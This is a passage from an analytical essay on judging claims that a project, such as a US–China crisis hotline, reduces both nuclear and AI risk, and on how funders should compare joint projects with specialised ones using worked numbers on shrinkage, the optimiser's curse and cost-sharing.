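A project contains many choices, such as whom to involve, what to build first and where to work. Lewis's test for animal charities applies to these too, since choices made to reduce nuclear risk are unlikely all to be right for AI risk. If an advocate is asked to redesign the project for its second goal and can't think of anything to change, that is a sign that the claim fails the test.

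A hotline passes this check to some extent, because the two goals call for noticeably different lines. Ruhl's earlier study found that most of a hotline's value in reducing nuclear risk may come from stopping a limited war from becoming an all-out one. A line for that purpose has to connect national leaders and keep working after nuclear explosions, electromagnetic pulses and cyberattacks, which existing lines might not do. For an illustrative estimate, Ruhl assumed a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war and a 20% chance that the war would escalate and kill a billion people. A stronger line that cut the chance of escalation from 20% to 19.98% would then save about 2,000 lives a year on average.

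Surviving a nuclear war is less important for a hotline that handles AI incidents. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a dedicated channel because existing ones fall short on speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Its example incidents include the theft of an advanced model by criminals or other non-state groups, and a compromised AI system that attacks infrastructure in several countries. American officials would then need to reach Chinese officials who understand the technology, and the two sides would need to have agreed beforehand what counts as an incident. Governments run their own nuclear forces, but a private company may be the first to know of an AI incident, and it would have to tell its own government before the two governments could discuss it.

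Resilience is on both lists because an AI-driven cyberattack could disable the line that officials would need to discuss the attack. Protecting the line from cyberattack is therefore the part of the project most likely to serve both goals. Shielding it from electromagnetic pulses mainly serves the nuclear goal, and training staff to understand AI models mainly serves the AI goal.

The choice of countries would also change. Someone concerned with nuclear war would rank pairs of countries by the size of their arsenals and their chance of fighting, so the United States and Russia would be near the top. For AI, the obvious pair is the United States and China, which lead in the technology. In September, those two governments announced the AI channel and the work on military crisis communications as separate items, which suggests that they don't regard the two as one project.

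Ruhl's cheaper option, an agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines, would leave the lines as they are. That needn't be suspicious, because adding a subject to an existing line costs little and would be reasonable even for a small benefit. It would be suspicious if someone argued that adding AI to a line designed for nuclear crises was among the best things anyone could do about AI.

### Ask specialists who have no stake

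An advocate's endorsement adds little. The best judges are people who know the second field and would lose nothing if the project got no credit. If every expert an advocate cites comes from the first field or received money from the project's supporters, the claim still lacks the evidence needed to credit it.

People who work on AI have also come up with the idea of a hotline. A US government commission on AI recommended an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on a 1972 agreement about incidents at sea. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell included a secure line to Beijing in a six-point plan for AI safety, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). This counts against the suspicion that only people attached to nuclear hotlines see value in an AI hotline.

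This evidence is weaker than it looks. Cantwell modeled her proposal on the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow, so she did not arrive at the idea independently of nuclear history. A think-tank study that developed the commission's proposal received money from the fund that Ruhl manages, as Ruhl disclosed, so a funder shouldn't count it as a separate opinion. The independent supporters have also said only that a hotline would be useful. Cantwell lists it as one of six measures without saying it is better than the other five, and the rest of her plan covers things like safety standards and independent audits.

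A funder could get a more useful opinion by asking several AI specialists to divide a hypothetical budget among a dozen projects, without saying which one is under consideration. The specialists may still favour their own field, so it would help to include some who have criticised the usual AI safety projects, and to ask everyone for reasons the funder can check.

### Search equally hard for harms

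If an advocate has ten pages on benefits and one sentence on harms, the difference probably reflects how hard they looked for each. One remedy is to pay a second person to write the opposing case with the same time and budget.

A search for harms from hotlines turns up several possibilities:

- A government could use the line to mislead its rival, for instance by calling a deliberate cyberattack an accident.
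- An unanswered call could look like a hostile act and make a crisis worse than if no line had existed.
- Notice of a major training run could tell a rival that it is falling behind and encourage it to cut corners on safety.
- Politicians could point to the line as proof that they had dealt with AI risk, and drop stricter measures.

The possible harms are as speculative as most of the benefits. Even for nuclear war, where hotlines have existed for over sixty years, it is uncertain whether they raise or lower the risk. Ruhl accepted in an earlier study that leaders might be more reluctant to escalate a war if they doubt they could communicate during it. A very reliable hotline could remove some of that caution.

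Looking for contrary evidence isn't enough if people then explain it away. In *Decoupling*, a 2020 talk to students, the philosopher David Manley recommends judging how strong the evidence is separately from what one already believed. He says that doing this even informally comes close to Bayesian reasoning. It means asking how likely the new fact would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false, before deciding what to conclude.

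Beijing's record of ignoring hotline calls in a crisis shows why this helps. Ruhl acknowledges that record but says it may be "an even stronger reason" to give hotlines more attention. If Beijing had answered every call, an advocate would surely have counted that in favour of hotlines too, but a fact and its opposite can't both be evidence that hotlines work.

Ruhl has a sensible point, but it concerns a different claim. The unanswered calls make a new line less likely to work. They may also make it more valuable to find out why Beijing doesn't answer, provided that someone can find the reason and do something about it. A funder might therefore reasonably refuse to pay for a new line but still pay for the research.

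We can put rough numbers on the first claim. Suppose that in a crisis China would leave calls unanswered 30% of the time if the lines basically work and 80% of the time if they don't. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the lines work would drop to 27% after one ignored call. The three cases together, two ignored and one answered, would leave them at 33%. An observer who had expected better should lower their estimate after this record, but not conclude that the lines don't work.

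### Say in advance what would count against the claim

We can't directly observe whether a hotline for AI incidents has prevented a catastrophe. If no one uses it for ten years, its supporters can say it kept everyone calm, and if officials do use it, supporters can say it proved its worth. It is harder to reinterpret events this way if supporters write down beforehand what result would count against their claim. If they can't name one, the claim is untestable and deserves little credit.

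The result has to concern an early step in the pathway, because the last steps may never be visible. For the US–China channel, a supporter might have written in September 2026 that within a year both governments would name the office responsible, agree on what kinds of incident warrant an alert, and complete a test call. If a serious AI incident then affected both countries and became public, someone should report having used the channel.

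The supporter should also write down how much failure would change their mind. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that officials will use and answer the channel. They think the governments are 80% likely to name staff within a year if officials will use and answer it, and 40% likely otherwise. If the governments name no staff within the year, the 30% should fall to 12.5%, which would cut the total in the original chain from 0.36% to 0.15%.

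It is too early to apply that test because the agreement is less than three months old. The lack of a start date or published procedures is only mild evidence against the channel, because governments often keep such details secret. A funder who expects secrecy should choose a result that would become public anyway, or ask former officials to report in confidence.

Measures of activity are weak evidence. The number of meetings held, papers published or officials attending would be much the same whether or not Beijing would answer in a crisis. Even the existence of a hotline is a weak test, as the unanswered calls of 2001 and 2023 showed.

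### How much evidence each claim needs

Stronger claims should require stronger evidence. Demanding all six checks in full would be unreasonable when someone says only that a project probably helps a little.

| Claim about AI risk | Evidence to ask for | The US–China incident line |
|---|---|---|
| It helps at all | A complete pathway, and a serious search for harms that finds nothing as large | Plausible |
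| It helps substantially | Also a size for each step, a comparison with what would happen anyway, and support from independent specialists | Uncertain, mainly because Beijing may not answer |
| It is near-best, by rank or by a stated share of the best | Also a comparison with strong specialist projects, using a version redesigned for AI risk | No comparison seems to exist |
| It is the best | The same comparison across the whole option set | No comparison seems to exist |

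Writing down the expected result in advance takes little enough effort to require at every level. Comparing the project with specialist projects takes the most work of any check, and advocates skip it most often, but only the two strongest claims depend on it completely.

### Whether the checks would rule out nearly everything

Someone who works on unprecedented risks might object that hardly any project could meet this standard. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate probabilities, and specialists disagree about the most basic questions. No government has used a hotline to end a nuclear war, yet most of a hotline's value may come from its potential to do so. The objector might add that if funders had insisted on proof in 1963, Washington and Moscow would not have had a hotline.

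The checks are better used to decide how much credit to give a second benefit, so that weak evidence earns a little credit instead of none. The objection would be right if the checks were pass-or-fail. The charity evaluator GiveWell takes a similar approach to lesser effects. It estimates a programme's main benefits in detail, then adjusts the total by rough percentages for benefits and harms outside the main calculation.

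Suppose a funder values a line's nuclear benefit at 100 units, and would value its AI risk benefit at 50 if the pathway worked as its advocate says. If the funder still sees a 10% chance of that after the checks, the AI benefit adds 5 units. The funder still counts it, but 5 units will rarely change which project they choose.

An advocate who learns that every plausible side benefit earns 5 units may list ten of them. This is another reason to search for harms, which should count against the project at the same partial weight. High stakes can also make a tiny credit look enormous, but they give no reason to prefer the hotline to a specialist project, because the same lives are at stake in every project that might prevent the disaster. If the disaster would kill eight billion people, reducing its chance by even 1 in 14,000 would save more than half a million lives on average, whichever project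 did it.

The same checks must apply to the specialist project. A programme to test AI models also depends on a chain of uncertain steps, such as whether the tests detect the dangerous behaviour and whether the company acts on the results. If a funder multiplies the probabilities of each step for the hotline but accepts the testing programme's benefit on trust, the comparison will be biased towards the testing programme.

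An advocate can get better evidence for some steps without waiting for a catastrophe. In an earlier study, Ruhl proposed an experiment in which teams play out a nuclear crisis, some with a working hotline and others without one, and researchers compare how often the crisis escalates. A similar game could begin with an AI incident and include players from both countries. Players may not behave like leaders in a real crisis, but the results would give funders better evidence than a guess about whether a call changes the outcome.

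## Choosing between one joint project and two specialised ones

Once a funder has tested a project's pathway and estimated its second benefit, they still have to compare it with giving the same money to a nuclear specialist, an AI specialist or both. The Tinbergen rule from economics seems to favour the specialists. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, Tinbergen (1952) treated policy as a set of equations, which usually have no solution if a government has more independent targets than instruments. Botman, in *Targets and Instruments*, a column for the International Monetary Fund, shortens this to one instrument per target.

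The short version can mislead, because the rule only sets the minimum number of instruments a government needs. Each instrument may still affect every target. A joint project produces nuclear and AI benefits in a fixed proportion, however large the grant, so a funder who wants a different proportion needs two projects, one of which can be the joint project.

One reader of *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* argued that donors should fund growth and forest protection separately, because it is harder to optimise for two objectives than for one. The reader's model for forest protection was Norway's pledge of up to $1 billion to conserve Brazilian rainforest, with payment depending on results that satellites can verify.

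A trial in Uganda shows why one payment may not serve both conservation and poverty reduction well. *The Inherent Trade-Off Between the Environmental and Anti-Poverty Goals of Payments* (Jayachandran, 2022) analyses the trial, which offered forest owners $28 a year for each hectare they left standing. Part of each payment makes up for the income an owner loses by not selling trees, and the rest makes the owner richer. A programme would save the most forest per dollar by paying owners just enough to make them comply, but that would leave them no richer. The trial saved forest, but there was no strong evidence that it improved owners' economic well-being overall. Among owners with little timber income to lose, those in villages with the programme placed themselves at 4.12 on average on a nine-step income ladder, against 3.72 for those in villages without it. There was no detectable difference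 among owners with more to lose.

### A test that adds two fractions

Suppose a nuclear specialist and an AI specialist each achieve results in proportion to their budget and do nothing for the other's goal. With the same money, a joint project achieves a fraction a of the nuclear specialist's reduction in nuclear risk and a fraction b of the AI specialist's reduction in AI risk.

A funder could instead give a share s of the money to the nuclear specialist and the rest to the AI specialist. This achieves s of the nuclear specialist's full result and 1 − s of the AI specialist's. The split does better than the joint project on both goals if s is greater than a and 1 − s is greater than b. Such a split exists only if

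a + b < 1

If a + b is greater than 1, no split can match the joint project on both goals. It does better on both goals than any split where s is between 1 − b and a. For example, if a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the joint project beats a split of 85% and 15% on both goals.

The sum also shows how many dollars' worth of specialist work each dollar in the joint project replaces. Suppose a funder wants the nuclear benefit that $9 million buys from one specialist and the AI benefit that $5 million buys from the other. The specialists would cost $14 million. The funder could instead spend $13 million by giving $10 million to the joint project, which provides all the nuclear benefit and $2 million worth of the AI benefit, and $3 million to the AI specialist for the rest.

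Agronomists use the same test to decide whether to grow two crops together, and call the sum the land equivalent ratio. *Comparing Performance of Crop Species Mixtures and Pure Stands* (Van der Werf, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a field that yields 12 tonnes of maize or 3 tonnes of soybeans per hectare when planted with one crop, and 9 tonnes of maize plus 1.5 tonnes of soybeans when planted with both. The ratio is 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25, so the mixture produces its harvest on 20% less land than separate fields would need. Reviews of many trials report average ratios of 1.16 to 1.32.

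Van der Werf and colleagues add two warnings that also apply to grants. First, the single crops must be grown at their best density, because any mixture looks good next to a badly planted maize field. Similarly, a and b are too high if the funder compares the joint project with mediocre specialists. Second, the land saving is an upper limit, because buyers may not want maize and soybeans in the proportion the mixture supplies.

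A mixture that passes the test may still not be the best use of a field. In the example it yields 10.5 tonnes in all, less than the 12 tonnes from maize alone. It earns more than either single crop only if a tonne of soybeans sells for between two and six times as much as a tonne of maize. In real trials, too, the best choice depends on what the farmer wants. *The productive performance of intercropping* (2023), Wageningen University's summary of 226 experiments, reports that mixtures do better when the aim is a variety of products but yield on average 4% less grain or calories than the most productive single crop. If the aim is protein, mixtures do better than the best single crop in 47% of cases, according to INRAE's *Using intercropping systems for sustainable global agricultural production*.

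### The same project against different alternatives

The choice depends on the funder's weights, just as a farmer's choice depends on crop prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder values a dollar's work by the nuclear specialist at 1 and a dollar's work by the AI specialist at 10. If an advocate is right that a joint project has an a of 0.9 and a b of 0.2, the project is worth 0.9 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.9 per dollar.

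That is nearly three times as much as the nuclear specialist and less than a third as much as the AI specialist. The table shows how large b must be for the joint project to beat other uses of the same dollar.

| Other use of the money | Value per dollar | Joint project is better if b exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialist | 1 | 0.01 |
| 90% nuclear specialist, 10% AI specialist | 1.9 | 0.10 |
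| Half to each specialist | 5.5 | 0.46 |
| AI specialist | 10 | 0.91 |

The evidence a funder needs therefore depends on what else the money could fund, so the same report could be enough for one funder and too little for another. If the money can only go to nuclear projects, the advocate has to show that the joint project would achieve just over 1% of what the specialised AI project would. If the money can go anywhere, the figure is 91%, so the joint project has to be near-best for AI risk.

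With constant returns, a funder who is free to choose has no reason to split the money between the specialists, because funding only the more valuable one is better than funding a mixture. The joint project beats that specialist only if the AI specialist is worth between (1 − a)/b and a/(1 − b) times as much per dollar as the nuclear specialist. With the advocate's figures, the range is 0.5 to about 1.1. If a + b is below 1, no such range exists, and a funder who can pay for either specialist should never choose the joint project, whatever weights they give the two goals.

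### Shrinking the estimate

A funder should not take the advocate's rough estimate of 0.2 at face value, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. A beer-rating site that GiveWell describes applied this caution by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. With those added, three perfect reviews give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

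The equivalent for a grant starts with a prior, meaning what the funder would have expected of b before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the errors both follow a bell curve, then

best guess = prior mean + weight × (estimate − prior mean)

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + (error spread ÷ prior spread)²)

where each spread is a standard deviation. Suppose the funder expects projects of this kind to have an average b of 0.02 with a spread of 0.05, and that estimates of b have an error of 0.15. The error is three times the prior spread, so the weight is 1/10. The best guess is 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.038, and the project's value falls from 2.9 to 1.28.

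Now a + b is only 0.938, so some split must do better on both goals. Giving 93% of the money to the nuclear specialist and 7% to the AI specialist achieves 0.93 instead of 0.9 for nuclear risk and 0.07 instead of 0.038 for AI risk. The funder who wanted $14 million worth of specialist work would spend about $14.6 million to get the same results using the joint project.

Shrinking the estimate changes the decision for a donor whose alternative is the 90/10 split, because that split is worth 1.9. A donor who can fund only nuclear projects would still prefer the joint project to the specialist, 1.28 to 1, and a donor with a free choice would still prefer the AI specialist.

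If the funder values the two specialists equally, the evidence matters more. The joint project's claimed total of 1.1 beats both specialists, but after shrinking it is worth 0.938 and loses to both. Now b must exceed 0.1 for the joint project to beat either specialist, so a better estimate is worth paying for. The joint project would win if a more careful study again found b to be 0.2, with an error below about 0.056.

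The main weakness of this method is that nobody knows the right prior. GiveWell asks whether the starting point for a deworming charity should be the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and points out that nobody has these averages anyway. For b, a funder might start from all nuclear projects or only from those that someone designed with AI in mind. The answer is sensitive to the spread of the prior:

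| Prior spread | Weight on the estimate | Best guess for b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.038 | 0.938 |
| 0.10 | 31% | 0.075 | 0.975 |
| 0.15 | 50% | 0.110 | 1.010 |

An advocate could fairly argue for the bottom row. If nuclear projects differ greatly in how much they reduce AI risk, a high estimate is more likely to be right. The bell curve also gives almost no probability to a rare project that achieves most of what the AI specialist does, and a heavy-tailed prior would shrink a high estimate by less. But the advocate would need some evidence that such projects exist, because a wide spread of estimates may only reflect large errors.

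A bolder claim can even lower the best guess. Suppose the advocate says 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the error doubles as well, to 0.3. The weight on the claim falls to 1/37, and the best guess falls from 0.038 to 0.030. GiveWell uses this property of the formula to explain why an enormous claim with almost no support should have almost no influence.

The formula corrects for random error but not for bias. If advocates' estimates are 0.1 too high on average, the funder should first reduce 0.2 to 0.1 and then shrink it, which gives 0.028. But a funder who has already lowered an estimate because it is unreliable should not lower it again for the same reason.

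### The optimiser's curse

Funders usually compare many projects and choose the one with the highest estimated total. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate will on average fall short of that estimate, even if no individual estimate is biased, because an option is more likely to come top if its estimate is too high.

Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an error of one standard deviation. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values differ. If they are one standard deviation apart, it averages 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), not the 0.22 in their original paper. A funder would pick the best of these three options 73% of the time.

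Suppose a funder compares ten nuclear projects that are equally good for nuclear risk and picks the one with the highest estimated b. With the prior and error used above, that estimate averages 0.26, while the project's true b averages 0.044. With a hundred projects, the averages rise to 0.42 and 0.060. A wider search therefore finds a slightly better project on average, but the estimate exceeds the true b by much more.

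Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) explains that the curse makes people too optimistic about what they chose, but does not necessarily mean that they chose badly. In the example, all the estimates are equally uncertain, so shrinking them leaves their order unchanged and the funder should still take the top one. The funder would be wrong to believe the 0.42 and turn down an AI specialist, or a split, because of it.

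When some estimates are much less reliable than others, the curse also leads to bad choices. The blogger titotal simulated a funder choosing among 30 charities in *The best cause will disappoint you*. The charities' true effects all came from the same distribution, but the estimates for half of them had errors four times as large. A funder who took the highest estimate chose an uncertain charity 93% of the time, and was usually wrong. Ignoring the uncertain charities saved nearly twice as many lives. The best strategy was to shrink every estimate using the formula above and then choose, which meant choosing a well-measured charity about 90% of the time.

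titotal assumed that the uncertain charities were no more varied in their true effects than the others. If their true effects had also been four times as varied, both groups would have deserved the same weight. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that reliability does differ between causes, since we know much less about the value of AI safety research than about the short-term benefits of giving people cash.

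Joint projects are especially exposed to this problem when their first benefit is fairly well understood and their second is a guess. Suppose two nuclear projects both have a first benefit, a, of 0.9. For the second benefit, b, one has a vague estimate of 0.2, with an error of 0.15, and the other has a careful estimate of 0.1, with an error of 0.03. The project with the vague estimate has the higher raw total, 2.9 against 1.9, but the lower total after shrinking, 1.28 against 1.69. Its estimate of b would have to be above 0.6 for it to rank first after shrinking.

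GiveWell makes some corrections of this kind. titotal reports that GiveWell multiplies the estimated effect of deworming on income by 0.13 because almost all the evidence comes from follow-ups to one experiment. GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the optimiser's curse, partly because the correction is difficult and partly because it thinks that close scrutiny of its top charities already reduces the problem. titotal doubts that scrutiny is enough if the estimate for one charity remains much more uncertain than the estimate for another.

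The curse affects specialists too. If the funder picked the AI specialist from hundreds of candidates, its value of 10 is probably too high and needs shrinking. If the joint project's total stays at 1.28, the specialist's value would have to fall by 87% to match it.

### Diminishing returns, side effects and harms

The test assumed that a specialist can use any amount of money equally well, but real projects run out of staff, good ideas or willing officials. Suppose the AI specialist can use only $5 million at a value of 10 per dollar, and nothing else the funder could support, apart from the joint project, is worth more than 1 per dollar. A funder with $8 million should give the specialist $5 million and the joint project the other $3 million, since the joint project is worth 1.28 per dollar. A joint project can therefore be the best use of the money left over once a better project has all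 it can use well. The funder should estimate a and b for the next dollar each project would receive, and ask the joint project's staff how much more money they can use well.

Specialists can also have side effects on each other's goals. If the funder expects nuclear projects to have an average b of 0.02, the nuclear specialist presumably deserves about that much credit too. That raises its value from 1 to 1.2 and cuts the joint project's advantage over it from 0.28 to 0.08. The joint project now needs a b above 0.03 to beat the nuclear specialist, and above 0.118 instead of 0.1 to beat splits. An advocate who credits the joint project with goodwill between governments, but gives a rival arms-control project no credit for the same thing, has left out part of the comparison. If the AI specialist's work made nuclear war more likely, the funder should subtract that harm, which would strengthen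 the case for the joint project.

A joint project's second effect may be harmful. With an AI weight of 10, even a small harm matters a great deal. If b were −0.02, the project would be worth 0.7, and if b were below −0.09, it would do more harm than good. In the example, the best guess after shrinking is 0.038, with a spread of about 0.047, so there is roughly a one in five chance that the project makes AI risk worse. The calculation already allows for this risk, because the best guess averages over good and bad outcomes. A funder who gives extra weight to avoiding harm would want a higher threshold.

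### When two funders share the cost

A joint project can be a good buy for two funders who each care about only one goal. The nuclear funder should pay at most 90 cents of each dollar it costs, since 90 cents would buy the same nuclear benefit from the specialist. If b is 0.2, the AI funder should pay at most 20 cents, so together they would pay up to $1.10 per dollar of cost. If they paid 85 and 15 cents, both would get more than their specialists offer for the same money, although neither would fund the project alone. If b is 0.038, they would pay at most 93.8 cents together, and the project should not go ahead on these terms. The most they would pay per dollar of cost is always a + b, so this is the same test in another form.

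Jayachandran proposes a similar arrangement for forest payments. Companies that buy carbon credits would pay the part that replaces owners' lost income, and aid agencies would pay some or all of the part that makes owners richer. Neither would have to pay for the other's goal. Aid agencies should still check that the money reaches people as poor as those they would otherwise help. In the Ugandan trial, poorer owners took part at about the same rate as richer ones and gave up less timber income, so more of the gain probably went to them.

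Sometimes the second benefit comes from an addition to a project that will go ahead anyway. The AI funder should then compare that benefit with the cost of the addition alone. If discussing AI on an existing crisis line added 3 cents to each dollar of the line's cost and produced a b of 0.038, the addition would do more for AI risk than giving 3 cents to the specialist. The AI funder should then pay for the addition and let other funders pay for the rest of the line.

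### Donors who can fund only nuclear work

A donor who is restricted to nuclear projects but also cares about AI only has to clear the lowest threshold in the table. Caring about AI can still change which nuclear project they should fund. With an AI weight of 10, a difference of 0.05 in b matters as much as a difference of 0.5 in a, so the AI term can dominate the choice among nuclear projects, just as one goal often dominates the total when the options are heavy-tailed.

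Suppose a third nuclear project has an a of only 0.5, but a careful study supports a b of 0.1 after shrinking. This project is worth 1.5, compared with 1.28 for the joint project and 1.2 for the nuclear specialist. By the donor's own weights, it is the best nuclear grant, even though it does half as much as the specialist to prevent nuclear war. Some donors will accept this, while others will take it as a sign that they don't really hold those weights, or that they should try to get the restriction lifted, since the AI specialist would do more than six times as much good with the money.

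If a fund raises money from the public for nuclear work, its donors may expect it to reduce nuclear risk as much as possible. It could set a minimum for a, such as 0.8, and use b only to choose among projects that meet that minimum, or it could tell donors how much weight it gives to AI.

Such a donor also has the most to lose from careless estimates of b. An error of 0.15 in b changes a project's total by 1.5, while the difference between a useless nuclear project and the best one is only 1. If the donor ranks projects by raw total, errors about AI will largely determine which nuclear projects get funded.
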